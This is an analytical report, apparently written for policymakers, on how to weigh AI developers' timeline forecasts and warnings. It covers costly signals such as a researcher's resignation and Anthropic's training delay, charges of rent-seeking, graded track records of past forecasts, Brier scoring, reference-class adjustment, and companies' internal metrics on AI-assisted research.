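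A distortion of this size makes a favourable study weaker evidence, but the study is still worth reading. Suppose that an independent study comes out favourable 80% of the time when a drug works and 20% of the time when it doesn't. A favourable result would raise an official's confidence that the drug works from 50% to 80%. If sponsorship raised the two rates of favourable results to 90% and 37%, sponsored studies would come out favourable 1.27 times as often overall, and a favourable result would raise the official's confidence to about 71%.

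The comparison with AI has serious limits. Manufacturers may choose to test more promising drugs, in which case part of the 1.27 is not distortion. A drug trial has a comparison group and usually a written plan, and regulators examine many of the results. A timeline forecast has none of these, so a developer has much more room to be wrong in its own favour. Drug companies also nearly always want a favourable result, whereas an AI developer may want to seem either more or less advanced than it is. The review supports a moderate discount for research backed by interested parties, but it doesn't establish how large the discount on a forecast should be.

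### The warnings of September 2026

For a particular statement or act, an official can ask what was sacrificed, who bore the loss, and what else would explain it. Several statements and acts from the autumn of 2026 can be examined this way.

On 8 September Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, announced his resignation in a post on X. He wrote that AI's developers "earnestly believe" it could kill everyone before the decade ends, and that this was not a marketing stunt. He had been at the company for four months, and employees receive no shares until they have stayed for six. Coxon told *Scoop* (Mills, 2026) that he therefore had nothing left to gain by "juicing up Anthropic's valuation".

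His resignation comes close to Spence's idea of a costly signal. If he had stayed two more months, he would have received shares shortly before Anthropic's stock market debut. Someone who did not believe the warning would have had every reason to wait, but two months of silence would have been harder for someone who thought the danger urgent. Mills contrasts him with researchers who resigned from Google over safety after years of work, when they presumably already had their shares.

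Other motives are possible. His post had more than 115 million views within about a day, and that attention can help someone who wants to campaign. He also still owned shares in OpenAI, his previous employer. His warning could have raised their value by making AI look powerful, or lowered it by encouraging strict regulation, so it's hard to say whether owning them gave him a reason to speak or to stay quiet. Neither motive explains very well why he left before November.

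Even if an official finds Coxon sincere, Coxon may still be mistaken. His main claim was about what people in the industry believe, which he was well placed to know because he had worked at two of the leading companies. He was less well placed to know whether those people are right about the end of the decade. He also said he had not seen Anthropic compromise on safety to beat its competitors, though he expected it to face pressure to do so. This criticism is more limited than many readers of his post would have assumed, and the admission makes him more credible, because someone trying to do as much damage as possible would have left it out.

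Several people still at Anthropic publicly agreed with Coxon. Hubinger wrote that "we really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans!", and Samuel Marks wrote that this could happen in the next few years (Solender, 2026, *Congress gripped by AI panic after doomsday warnings*). Hubinger has put the chance of this within a decade at more than 10%. They gave up less than Coxon did, since they kept their jobs, but they embarrassed their employer just before it sold shares, which an ambitious employee would normally avoid.

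Agreement among a developer's staff is also weaker evidence than it looks because people who already think that AI is near and dangerous are more likely to apply to a company known for saying so. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, worries that applicants may praise Anthropic's responsible practices partly because the company wants people who fit its culture. A shared belief could therefore come from hiring as well as from what staff have seen in unreleased models. An official could separate the two by asking staff which observations changed their minds, and when.

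### The charge of rent-seeking

Members of Congress disagreed about the warnings. Senator Ted Cruz, the Republican who chairs the Senate Commerce Committee, saw what "appeared to be rent-seeking by giant companies", according to Raw Story's *'I'm not buying it': Republicans scoff at apocalyptic AI warnings* (2026). Rent-seeking is using political influence to gain income without producing more of value. Cruz thought the companies wanted rules that would lock in their dominance and keep out new competitors. Senator Rick Scott said that as governor of Florida he had often met businesses that asked for regulation but really wanted less competition. Senator Ted Budd asked whether the companies were creating demand for security products that they would later sell.

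The suspicion is reasonable, because a request for regulation is easy to make and may bring a large reward. An official can test it by looking at the details of the request. A company that mainly wanted protection would ask for rules that are expensive for small rivals, cancel stricter state laws and shield it from lawsuits. OpenAI did ask for a federal law that overrides state laws on the same risks. Amodei took nearly the opposite position in November. Mowshowitz quotes him as writing that a federal law should mostly set a minimum, that states should be free to go further in most areas, and that obeying the law should not protect a company from liability for harm.

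The charge therefore fits OpenAI's request on state laws better than Amodei's. But OpenAI and Anthropic both want other things that could help them, and an essay commits a company to little. The amendments that a company's lobbyists propose once Congress has a draft bill would be better evidence of what the company wants.

Even if the charge of rent-seeking is correct, the forecast could still be true, because a company may see a real danger and also notice that the remedy would hurt its competitors. In terms of the earlier example, Cruz has given officials a good reason to think that developers would issue such warnings even if they were false. That brings the likelihood ratio closer to 1 and leaves the official near the prior, but it is not evidence that powerful AI is far away. Some in Cruz's party also disagree with him. Representative Jay Obernolte, the Republican who chairs the House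 AI task force, said that the sooner Congress could act, the better.

Governments should allow for sceptics' interests as well as developers'. A politician who has opposed regulating AI has a motive to believe the warnings are a sales pitch, just as one who has long wanted regulation has a motive to believe Coxon.

### "The easiest way not to build superintelligence"

Some critics looked at what developers did rather than what they asked for. When Amodei and Sam Altman called for a slowdown in September, David Sacks replied that "the easiest way not to build superintelligence" was for the two companies to agree not to. Sacks chairs President Trump's council of science advisers and was the White House's lead official on AI until March. *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down* (Constantin, 2026) reports that he told the companies to go ahead and slow down, but to stop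 asking for a suspension of antitrust law "so you can form a cartel". He also rejected an approval process that would replace product liability, the law that makes companies pay for harm their products cause. In *Republican Lawmakers Question Big Tech's AI Doomsday Warnings* (Prior, 2026), Representative Troy Downing similarly said that executives who predict doom could stop it "in their own shops".

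People who believe that their own work may kill everyone would normally stop doing it, but the AI companies carried on. That should make officials less confident that the companies' leaders hold this belief as strongly as they say.

Developers can answer that a company that stops alone loses revenue and its lead, while the danger from everyone else's work remains almost the same. Each company might sincerely want all of them to slow down and still refuse to go first. Sacks would reply that they can agree among themselves, but the subscribers' lawsuit over that same weekend's statements shows that even talking publicly about such an agreement carries some legal risk. His argument is strongest when applied to measures that a company can take alone without giving up much. Amodei committed Anthropic to one such measure without waiting for others when he promised to let outside evaluators work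 inside the company with access like an employee's. Altman said OpenAI would do the same, according to *Sam Altman backs Dario Amodei's call to slow down* (Constantin, 2026). Amodei wrote in November that Anthropic had begun working with such evaluators.

### Anthropic's delay

Anthropic then slowed down alone, at least briefly. On 30 November Amodei announced that it had delayed pretraining, the first stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. He said that no particular incident had prompted the decision, and that Anthropic would use the time to align the model and protect it from theft. Anthropic was also moving more than 100 technical staff from building models to safety and security work, on top of dozens it had already moved. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*, reports that Anthropic's shares rose roughly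 7% when the market opened. They closed up 15.9%, at $106.45.

By delaying, Anthropic most obviously gives up some of its lead. Amodei called six weeks "substantial", because American developers are rarely more than a few months apart and rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese ones. If Anthropic were three months ahead of its nearest rival, six weeks would use up almost half of that lead. The immediate loss of sales is probably small because, as Rojas (2026) notes in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*, the delay doesn't affect the products that Anthropic already sells. An outsider would also need to know whether the company had the chips, data and staff ready to start in November, because it gives up nothing if the delay would have happened anyway.

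Anthropic's shareholders, including its own leaders and staff, would normally lose money from a weaker competitive position, but on the day they became richer. That gain does not show that the delay was free publicity, because whether a signal is costly depends on what the company expected to lose when it decided. Amodei could not have been sure how investors would react to his first major decision of this kind since the company went public.

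The one-day rise in the share price is also hard to interpret. Investors may have thought the delay made an accident or a harsh new law less likely. They may have taken it as a sign that the next model was unusually powerful and would sell well. Or they may have been reacting to something else, such as the rumours Nolan describes from that weekend that Anthropic had made a breakthrough in using AI to defeat encryption. The company had not confirmed the rumours, and some experts thought they were probably overblown. The shares had also been trading for less than two weeks, so nobody knew much about how they normally moved.

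Anthropic had other reasons to want good publicity about safety. Earlier in November a coalition organised by the Center for AI Safety had declared that Anthropic was not a safe AI laboratory, and on the day of the company's stock market debut more than 100 people protested outside its headquarters, where Coxon spoke. Amodei made his announcement in an essay that also set out the laws he wanted, including a waiting period before a much stronger model could help to build the next one, and a visible sacrifice makes such requests more persuasive.

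The delay is a fairly weak signal by Spence's test, because a company might announce it whether or not it believed its own warnings. A company that privately doubted them would expect its next model to be an ordinary improvement, so it might think that six weeks mattered little, and it would still gain the goodwill. A company that believed them would expect the delay to improve safety, but it would also think that it was giving up more of a very important lead. If an official initially gave the warnings a 20% chance of being true, and judged the delay to be one and a half times as likely if they were true as if they were false, that estimate would rise only to about 27%.

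Some people who take the danger seriously thought Anthropic had done too little. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, called Dario Amodei's essay a step in the right direction but argued that making the risk very small would require slowing down for many years. When developers temporarily changed their pace earlier, Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, told Fortune (2026) that the industry needed "predictable, verifiable pacing" instead of case-by-case decisions. Verification also matters for judging sincerity, because outsiders can tell what a developer gave up by delaying only if they can verify the delay.

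Anthropic has said that it will extend the delay if it isn't satisfied with its progress on safety by January. If it does so while a rival releases a better model and takes its customers, publicity will be a much less convincing explanation for the delay.

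## Checking how earlier forecasts turned out

A developer can sacrifice a lot to warn about very powerful AI and still be wrong about when it will arrive. The most direct way to check accuracy is to see how earlier forecasts turned out. Officials should also check forecasts by sceptics and professional forecasters, because otherwise they will compare the developers' record with an imaginary perfect one.

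### Keeping a fair record

People tend to remember forecasts that failed absurdly or came true spectacularly, and published lists are often just as selective. Keenable's *AI predictions that missed their deadlines* contains 44 statements. It shows that each speaker has been wrong at least once, but readers can't use it to work out how often, because it leaves out the forecasts that came true.

AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) records successes as well as failures. By September it had settled five of its eleven forecasts, and only one of those had come true, the forecast that an AI would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. But the site chooses "the loudest public predictions", which are probably bolder than most, so its 20% success rate may understate how accurate AI forecasts are in general.

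The State of AI Report, an annual review of the field, ends each edition with about ten predictions for the next twelve months and grades all of them in the next edition. Of the 69 predictions made from 2018 to 2025, 33 (48%) came true, 13 partly came true and 23 failed. The report could not leave out the failures because it had already published the full list. But readers can't tell whether 48% is a good result without knowing how hard the predictions were.

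A ministry could keep a similar record for developers. It would first choose its sources, such as every company blog post and public interview by four chief executives over two years. One official would extract every forecast that gives a date, including forgotten ones, and write down what would count as each coming true, without looking up what happened. A second official would then check whether each did.

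An official checking a forecast needs its original wording, because later reports can misstate it. In March 2025 Dario Amodei said AI would be writing 90% of code in "three to six months", according to the transcript of the Council on Foreign Relations' *CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic*. Ten months later, Fortune (2026) gave the range as six to nine months, which would have moved his deadline from September to December 2025.

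Forecasts that people only recall making shouldn't count. Amodei told the same audience that in 2019 he and his colleagues had predicted models that would earn billions of dollars and help people write code within five years. They may well have. But people who made bad predictions in 2019 have no reason to bring them up, so including remembered forecasts would make forecasters look more accurate than they were.

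### Scoring

When a forecaster gives a probability, an official can use the Brier score, which the meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed in 1950 for judging weather forecasts:

> Brier score = (p − o)²

Here p is the probability the forecaster gave, between 0 and 1, and o is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better. Someone who gives a 90% chance to an event that doesn't happen scores 0.9², or 0.81, while someone who gave it 30% scores 0.09. If the event does happen, the first forecaster scores 0.01 and the second 0.49. Always answering 50% scores 0.25 every time, so a forecaster whose average is above 0.25 has done worse than someone who gave that answer to every question.

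The score penalizes exaggerated confidence. If six out of ten events happen, a forecaster who gave each event a 90% chance averages 0.33, while one who gave each a 60% chance averages 0.24, which is better. Both thought every event would probably happen, but the first was too confident.

Most executives give no probability, so nobody can calculate a Brier score for them. Many also use words such as "may", which leave a forecast true even if the event doesn't happen. An official can record whether the event happened by the date given, but should not treat the result as a measure of how well the speaker judges uncertainty.

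Amodei's forecast at the same meeting was a rare exception. He expected models as intelligent as Nobel Prize winners across many fields in two, three or "maybe four" years, with "70 or 80 percent" confidence. At a probability of 75% and using the latest date, his forecast will score about 0.06 if such models exist by March 2029 and about 0.56 if they don't.

His figure doesn't fit well with what Anthropic had written a month earlier, after a summit in Paris. The company expected a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" possibly by 2026 or 2027 and "almost certainly" no later than 2030. If "almost certainly" means 95%, and the two descriptions mean the same thing, Amodei would have to put four fifths of his remaining probability on the period between March 2029 and the end of 2030. Yet he had also said that the technology might stop improving. An official could ask the company which statement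 it stands by.

### The developers' record

Elon Musk has made some of the boldest forecasts. Morris reported one in *Elon Musk predicts AI will be smarter than humans by next year* (2024), and Gizmodo's *Elon Musk Predicts AGI by 2026* (2025) described another of his past forecasts. Sam Altman made the two forecasts below in his 2025 essays *Reflections* and *The Gentle Singularity*.

| Speaker and date | Words | Source | Outcome by early December 2026 |
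|---|---|---|---|
| Musk, April 2024 | "AI that is smarter than any one human", by the end of 2025 | Morris | Missed |
| Musk, May 2024 | AGI "next year" | Gizmodo | Missed; in late 2025 he suggested it might come in 2026 |
| Altman, January 2025 | In 2025 "we may see the first AI agents 'join the workforce'" | *Reflections* | Disputed |
| Anthropic, February 2025 | "Possibly by 2026 or 2027 (and almost certainly no later than 2030)" | Anthropic | Open |
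| Amodei, March 2025 | AI writing "90 percent of the code" in "three to six months" | Council on Foreign Relations | Missed for code in general; later largely true at Anthropic |
| Amodei, March 2025 | "We may actually hit that this year", about models that need Anthropic's third level of safeguards | Council on Foreign Relations | Happened in 2025 |
| Altman, June 2025 | 2026 "will likely see the arrival of systems that can figure out novel insights" | *The Gentle Singularity* | Came true |
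| OpenAI, November 2025 | "Very small discoveries" in 2026; "pretty confident" of more significant ones in 2028 and beyond | *AI progress and recommendations* | Too cautious |

The table covers well-known forecasts, so it does not give a success rate, but it does show where graders can reasonably disagree. AI Forecast Ledger marks Altman's forecast about agents joining the workforce as a miss. The AI Futures Project, a small research group, had similarly predicted that AI systems would work more like employees during 2025, especially in coding. The group's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) rated that prediction "fairly accurate", partly because a coding agent Anthropic had released that year was bringing in over $500 million a year by September. Both verdicts are defensible, since agents had changed programming but few other jobs, and Altman did not define "joining the workforce".

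Amodei's forecast about code is similar. He didn't say whose code he meant, and his audience would reasonably have assumed everyone's. Fortune reported in January 2026 that the forecast had proved largely true at Anthropic, and judged that Amodei had been better at predicting AI's capabilities than its effects on the world. He could see his own company's programmers adopting the technology, but other firms had older software, different security rules and less reason to hurry.

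OpenAI underestimated its own field in its forecast about discoveries. In September 2026 AI seems to have solved a Millennium Prize problem, one of seven famous mathematical problems that each carry a million-dollar prize, though full validation could take several years. By October it had solved hundreds of other important open problems. These results are hard to describe as very small discoveries, and they came more than a year before the period in which OpenAI was "pretty confident" of larger ones.

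These results come from *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026), which compares predictions by company leaders, AI researchers, trained forecasters and Todd himself with 18 months of progress. Todd concludes that company leaders were the only group that was mostly too optimistic, and only slightly. Someone who had expected their six-month forecasts to take six to eighteen months would have done well, although Musk's forecasts fail even with that adjustment. Todd has an interest too, because in March 2025 he argued that there was a significant chance of AGI by 2030. But he also published his own failures, including having given AI only a 7% chance of solving a major open problem in mathematics by the end of 2027.

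### How the outsiders make their forecasts

**Surveys of researchers.** The largest surveys question people who have published at leading AI conferences. They know the subject, but many have no practice in forecasting, and the wording of a question can greatly change their answers. Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 of them in 2023 for *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*. The combined answers gave a 50% chance that machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2047, and the same chance that they could do so for every occupation by 2116. An occupation consists of tasks, so the two dates should be close together. The 69-year gap suggests that many respondents had no settled view.

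In a 2025 survey by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, 76% of respondents doubted that scaling up current approaches would yield AGI. Nobody can score this as a forecast because the question had no date. It also isn't clear what would prove the majority wrong. Much of the progress since then has come from training models on problems with checkable answers and letting them reason for longer, which supporters of scaling would count as scaling but sceptics could count as a new approach. Salvaggio also reports that 77% preferred work on systems with an acceptable balance of risks and benefits to the direct pursuit of AGI, but that preference has no bearing on when AGI might arrive.

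**Trained forecasters.** The Forecasting Research Institute runs the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which regularly surveys AI experts, members of the public and superforecasters (people with outstanding records at predicting mainly political and economic events). Its questions have definitions and dates, and it publishes the participants' reasoning, so outsiders can check what went wrong. In one case, the institute asked panellists how the panel itself would later judge AI progress, then reported the answers as if they were ordinary probabilities. It corrected the report after readers objected.

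**Prediction platforms.** Anyone can forecast on Metaculus, which continually updates the combined forecast. Its long-range AI forecasts have been unstable. In 2023 The Decoder reported that the site's users expected a "weakly general" AI in January 2026. A year earlier they had expected it in October 2042, and in early 2020 they had expected it in 2050. By mid-2026, after the January date had passed, the forecast had moved to September 2027. The jump of nearly 17 years in one year is more worrying than the missed date, because the forecast is a median, meaning forecasters think the event equally likely to come before or after it.

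The criterion may also have delayed the result. It required one system to do the mathematics section of an American college admissions test from a picture, explore all 24 rooms of an old video game, and explain how it worked. Developers have little commercial reason to demonstrate that combination.

In April 2025 the AI Futures Project published *AI 2027*, a month-by-month story of how AI might automate AI research and then far exceed human abilities. The project regularly compares events with the story and adjusts its forecasts. If events move at 75% of the predicted pace, for example, a milestone that the story places 24 months after publication would arrive after 32 months.

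The AI Futures Project's first review of its forecast, covering 2025, found that measurable progress was going at about 65% of the predicted pace. That figure averaged the predictions by category. Counting every prediction equally would have given 75% or more, so the result partly depended on a choice the project made after seeing the data. The project had expected a score of 85% by mid-2025 on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software problems, but the best model reached 74.5%. It also admitted that a graph published with the original forecast contained an error. By August 2026 it put the pace at 70–90%, but it had wrongly expected China to bring its AI companies' work together by the middle of that year.

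The authors moved their dates later during 2025 and have since moved them earlier. In AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Daniel Kokotajlo moved his median for the full automation of coding from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Eli Lifland moved his from early 2032 to mid-2030. They brought their forecasts forward again in November, after METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as it had historically.

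### What the outsiders now expect

| Forecasters | Event | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| AI Futures Project, November 2026 | A company would rather rely only on AI researchers than on the world's best human team without AI | Probably during 2027, if nobody deliberately slows down |
| Metaculus users, mid-2026 | Someone announces the first general AI system | Median November 2030; range March 2028 to October 2036 |
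| LEAP superforecasters, April–May 2026 | Most of the panel agrees that AGI exists | 80% before 2100; if so, median 2047 |
| LEAP experts, April–May 2026 | The same | 80% before 2100; if so, median 2050 |
| AI researchers, 2023 survey | AI can do the work of an AI researcher | Even chance by about 2060 |

*Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) gives the first forecast, and the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) gives the two LEAP forecasts. Kannegieter cites the 2060 date in *AI Timelines and National Security* (2024) and warns that people who chose to answer the survey may have differed from those who didn't.

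In the LEAP result, experts gave an 80% chance that AGI would arrive this century, and then estimated when it would arrive if it does. Multiplying the two probabilities gives roughly a 40% chance by 2050 and about 20% by 2039. Even the 2039 figure is high enough to matter to a government. A newspaper could fairly easily leave out the condition and report that "experts expect AGI by 2050".

The forecasts are also about different events. LEAP's AGI must be on sale, cost at most five times as much as human labour, and outperform professionals who are better than 90% of their colleagues on at least 90% of the useful tasks in every mainly non-physical job. Someone could expect AI to take over AI research in 2028 and still expect LEAP's AGI in the 2040s. *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027* (Tadepalli, 2026) makes a related objection to the AI Futures Project, which also gives a 35–65% chance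 that AI will match or beat top experts at virtually all intellectual work by the end of 2027. METR's findings concern the automation of AI research, but people who expect a long wait mostly think progress will slow after that, for lack of data from other fields. METR's report has no evidence about whether such a slowdown will happen.

METR would not have been surprised by a figure anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times the historical pace, so the new forecasts depend heavily on an uncertain estimate. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, collects revisions that several other people made in response to the same report, so an official shouldn't count each one as separate evidence.

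### Mathematics, coding and cyber tasks

Forecasters outside the companies have mostly underestimated recent progress on measurable tasks. One of the coding examples below comes from the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, published a survey in which 421 people predicted how AI would do in 2025. Most of the other figures come from Todd.

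| Measure | Forecasters | Forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solving a famous open problem in mathematics | Over 1,000 AI researchers, December 2024 | About 2054 | Apparently September 2026 |
| FrontierMath, very hard mathematics problems | Todd, August 2025 | 32% by the end of 2026 | 94% by September 2026 |
| FrontierMath | 421 survey participants | 40% by the end of 2025 | 40.7% |
| LiveCodeBench Pro (Hard), difficult programming problems | LEAP experts, late 2025 | 14% in 2026 | At least 33%, soon after the survey closed |
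| Longest software tasks that AI completes 80% of the time, measured by how long they take a human expert | LEAP experts, April–May 2026 | 3.4 hours by the end of 2026 | 3.1 hours on 8 May |
| SWE-bench Verified | 421 survey participants | 88% by the end of 2025 | 80.9% |
| Cybench, professional hacking exercises | 421 survey participants | 62% by the end of 2025 | 82% |

Some of these errors are less significant than they look. The 33% on the programming test came from solving five of 15 problems, so one more or one fewer would have changed the score by almost seven points. But LEAP's experts had not expected 33% until the end of 2030, and Todd reports that AI had reached 53% by the end of 2025.

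Todd attributes his underestimates of AI progress to two mistakes. Progress had sped up in 2024, and he wrongly assumed it would slow partway back to its earlier rate. He also misjudged how test scores rise. If AI improves at a steady rate, a score can double from 2% to 4% and then take about the same time to double from 10% to 20%. Someone who sees a two-point rise and expects another will forecast a score that is far too low.

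The hacking forecasts failed for different reasons. Epoch AI read participants' explanations and found that some had expected developers not to disclose high scores, because a model that is good at hacking attracts scrutiny. Others thought the exercises were hard and didn't look at the trend. A government that cares about cyberattacks should remember both mistakes when it reads a reassuring forecast.

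Survey participants also estimated the probability that OpenAI would raise its own danger ratings for its models during 2025. The median estimates were 60% for cybersecurity, 65% for models acting autonomously, and 30% for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. OpenAI raised all three ratings. The Brier scores are 0.16, 0.12 and 0.49, an average of about 0.26, which is slightly worse than the 0.25 from answering 50% each time. Three questions are too few to conclude that the participants are poor forecasters, but they were unusually well informed and already took AI's dangers seriously, and their estimate was least accurate for weapons, the deadliest of the three categories.

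Prominent sceptics were no better at predicting what AI would be able to do. In August 2024 Kannegieter argued against a popular forecast of AGI by 2027, stating that large language models "can't reason". He pointed to ARC, a set of abstract visual puzzles on which the best AI scored 43% and people averaged 84%. Less than five months later OpenAI's o3 model scored 87.5% on a version of the test, using a great deal of computing power. In July 2025 Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, made a prediction about AI's progress in mathematics that the AI critic Gary Marcus called "pure fantasy". AI then made the kind of progress Schmidt had predicted.

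Kannegieter's main conclusion, that AGI by 2027 was too optimistic, may still prove right. A sceptic can be wrong about each particular obstacle and still be right about the date, because there may be other obstacles. Most forecasters were right to expect little effect on employment and economic output by now. Participants in Epoch AI's survey expected 2% of Americans to name technology as the country's most important problem, and only about 0.6% did. But they underestimated the combined yearly revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, forecasting $16 billion when the companies were earning at a rate of $30.4 billion a year by the end of 2025.

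All of these results come from a short period of fast AI progress, so anyone inclined to expect fast progress would have scored well on nearly every question. The same people may get most questions wrong if progress slows in 2027.

### Correcting for the usual error

Governments already have a method for correcting promoters' optimistic estimates. When builders estimate the cost of a railway, officials find a reference class, a group of similar completed projects, and check how far those projects' cost estimates were from the final costs, rather than arguing about the new railway itself. They then adjust the builders' estimate by the usual error.

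The best-known evidence comes from *Underestimating Costs in Public Works Projects* (2002), in which Bent Flyvbjerg, Mette Skamris Holm and Søren Buhl compared estimated and actual costs for 258 transport projects in 20 countries. Nearly nine in ten cost more than the estimate. The average overrun was 45% for railways, 34% for bridges and tunnels, and 20% for roads. Estimates had not improved in 70 years.

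The British government turned such findings into rules. Under Department for Transport guidance from 2004, the promoter of a railway estimated at £1 billion should budget £1.4 billion for an even chance of staying within budget and £1.57 billion for an 80% chance. The Treasury's guidance covers other kinds of project. For equipment and development, which includes software and "leading edge" projects, it adds up to 200% to the estimated capital cost and up to 54% to the estimated duration. Officials start from the upper figure and lower it as the promoter shows that it has dealt with particular risks.

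OpenAI's goal of an automated AI researcher by March 2028 was 18 months away when the company restated it in September 2026. Lengthening those 18 months by the Treasury's 54% would give January 2029. Todd's rule, that what developers forecast takes up to three times as long as they say, would give a date as late as March 2031. An official who used Musk's AGI forecasts as the reference class could not calculate a date, because Musk's deadline has moved back by about a year each year.

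Another possible class is every past forecast of human-level AI. In 1965 Herbert Simon, one of the field's founders, predicted that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a person can do, and others have made similar predictions since. Every forecast whose date has passed was wrong. But that would be true of any invention before it arrived, so officials can use this class as a reason to be suspicious, but not to work out how suspicious to be.

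AI also differs from railways in ways that no adjustment can fix. Late railways still open, but AI that improves itself without human help might never arrive, so the official needs to estimate the chance that it never will, as well as allow for a longer schedule. Railway promoters nearly always err in the same direction, while AI developers have erred in both. Past delays will also overstate future ones if AI really is speeding up AI research, or understate them if human review or computing power becomes a bottleneck.

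Officials can still use Todd's range of one to three times the stated period as a reasonable starting point for forecasts about a measurable ability in the next year or so. But nobody has tested the range on forecasts of several years, and it comes from a period of rapid progress.

### How much weight each group has earned

Developers have earned substantial weight for their forecasts of what their models will be able to do within about a year, because they see results before anyone else and their recent forecasts have been closer than those of most outsiders. They have earned much less for their forecasts of how quickly other people will use AI. Track records also differ between individuals. In 2024 Musk predicted AGI within about a year, and he made much the same prediction in 2025, so another one from him should hardly change an official's view.

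The best outside sources for short-range forecasts of test scores have been people who follow AI closely and extrapolate its trends, such as the AI Futures Project and the participants in Epoch AI's survey. Superforecasters have a good record in forecasting politics and economics, so they may be more useful on whether a legislature will pass a law or how fast businesses will adopt AI. Officials should assume that superforecasters' estimates of AI's abilities are probably too low, though these forecasters are adjusting. Surveys of researchers are useful for learning which obstacles specialists take seriously, but given their record, the dates in them deserve very little weight.

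Metaculus is most useful for questions that will be settled soon under a clear rule. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) reports that AI systems now equal or beat the best human forecasters on these questions. A ministry can therefore get a competent short-range forecast within minutes, whereas a team of superforecasters would take weeks and cost thousands of dollars. Researchers don't yet know how much worse AI systems do on less conventional questions, such as how one event would change the chances of another.

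Nobody has a track record of predicting when AI will take over AI research or reach AGI, because neither has happened. Accuracy on nearer-term questions is a limited guide. In Epoch AI's survey, people who expected machines to surpass humans at every task by 2030 did about as well on the 2025 questions as people who expected it later. Skill in other fields may not carry over either. Ramez Naam, who foresaw the fall in the price of solar power and batteries long before most people, makes a sceptical case about self-improving AI in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (2026). His record is a reason to read his arguments, but there were decades of data on solar prices and there is almost none on self-improving AI.

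On those long-range questions, officials should therefore keep the whole range of forecasts, from 2027 to the second half of the century, instead of picking the group they trust most or taking an average. They can narrow the range by asking all the groups, including developers, for probabilities on the same questions that will be settled within a year, such as whether an AI system will complete a month-long research project without help or whether a second developer will report the same acceleration as Anthropic. The answers would show where the groups disagree, and officials would have the first scores before March 2028.

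## Reading the figures companies publish about their own research

Nobody has a track record of predicting when AI will take over AI research, so it helps to know how much of that research AI already does. Most of the evidence is internal metrics, figures that a company gathers about its own work. Anthropic published some in June and September 2026, and OpenAI in September and November. In *When AI Builds AI*, Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) complains that outsiders depend almost entirely on such patchy, voluntary releases.

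### Four kinds of figure

A figure may describe inputs (how much AI the researchers use), activity (how much code they write or how many experiments they run), task success (how often AI finishes a piece of work) or results (whether the models are improving faster). A government worried about recursive self-improvement mainly needs to know about results, but most published figures describe the other three.

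| Kind | Anthropic | OpenAI | Why it could rise without faster progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inputs | How it divides its computing power | 5.7 agent-workdays a day per researcher; median use worth $2,400 a day | Agents run for longer or cost more |
| Activity | Claude writes over 80% of merged code; engineers merge eight times as much; Claude leads 26% of research and development | More code and more experiments | The extra work is less valuable |
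| Task success | 76% on the most open-ended coding tasks | 46% on two-to-four-hour tasks, unaided | Researchers delegate easier tasks |
| Results | Capability index; pretraining loss | Capability index; pretraining loss | The company has more chips, or people had a good idea |

Companies may sort their figures differently. In its November report, *The jagged frontier*, OpenAI listed lines of code and numbers of experiments under "Outputs", next to its capability index. Code and experiments are outputs of a researcher's work, but they contribute to better models only if they yield useful results.

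### How much researchers use agents

By mid-August, OpenAI was running coding agents for 3.1 eight-hour workdays per human workday in its research organisation. The median researcher used more than $600 of AI a day, and researchers at the 90th percentile used more than $7,000. By October these figures had reached $2,400 and $23,000, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026). OpenAI's November report put the average at 5.7 agent-workdays per researcher per day, according to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026).

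These figures leave little doubt that OpenAI's researchers rely on agents. But eight hours in which an agent makes no progress count as much as eight hours in which it fixes a serious fault. The dollar amounts are list prices, which OpenAI doesn't pay. They can rise because researchers switch to a more expensive model or because a new model writes more before it answers. OpenAI also counts anyone in its research organisation as a "researcher", including people who manage projects or build infrastructure.

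A survey in the November report gives a rough idea of what this agent time is worth. The median of 101 respondents would hypothetically give up 40% of their team's headcount to keep frontier coding agents for three months. If a team's output is proportional to its size, six people with agents would then produce as much as ten without, or about 1.7 times as much each. On that assumption, 5.7 days of agent time add about as much as two thirds of a day of human work. The true value may be lower, since people asked to give up colleagues would probably start with the least productive. An official who heard only "5.7 agent-workdays" might think OpenAI's research staff had grown nearly sevenfold.

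### Code, experiments and staff estimates

As of May 2026, Claude wrote more than 80% of the code that Anthropic merged into its codebase, up from the low single digits before February 2025. Anthropic calls this figure conservative because its attribution system misses some of Claude's work and because the remaining lines include code that other software generated automatically. Anthropic's leaders have publicly said 90% or more, but that figure includes scripts and experimental code.

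Anthropic gives two baselines for its other headline figure. In the introduction to *When AI builds itself*, it says engineers ship eight times as much code per quarter as they did "from 2021-2025". Later, it says the typical engineer merges eight times as much per day as in 2024. Output per engineer was flat until 2024 and rose during 2025, so the two multiples should differ. For example, if output in 2025 averaged twice the earlier level, eight times the 2024 level would be about 6.7 times the 2021-2025 average.

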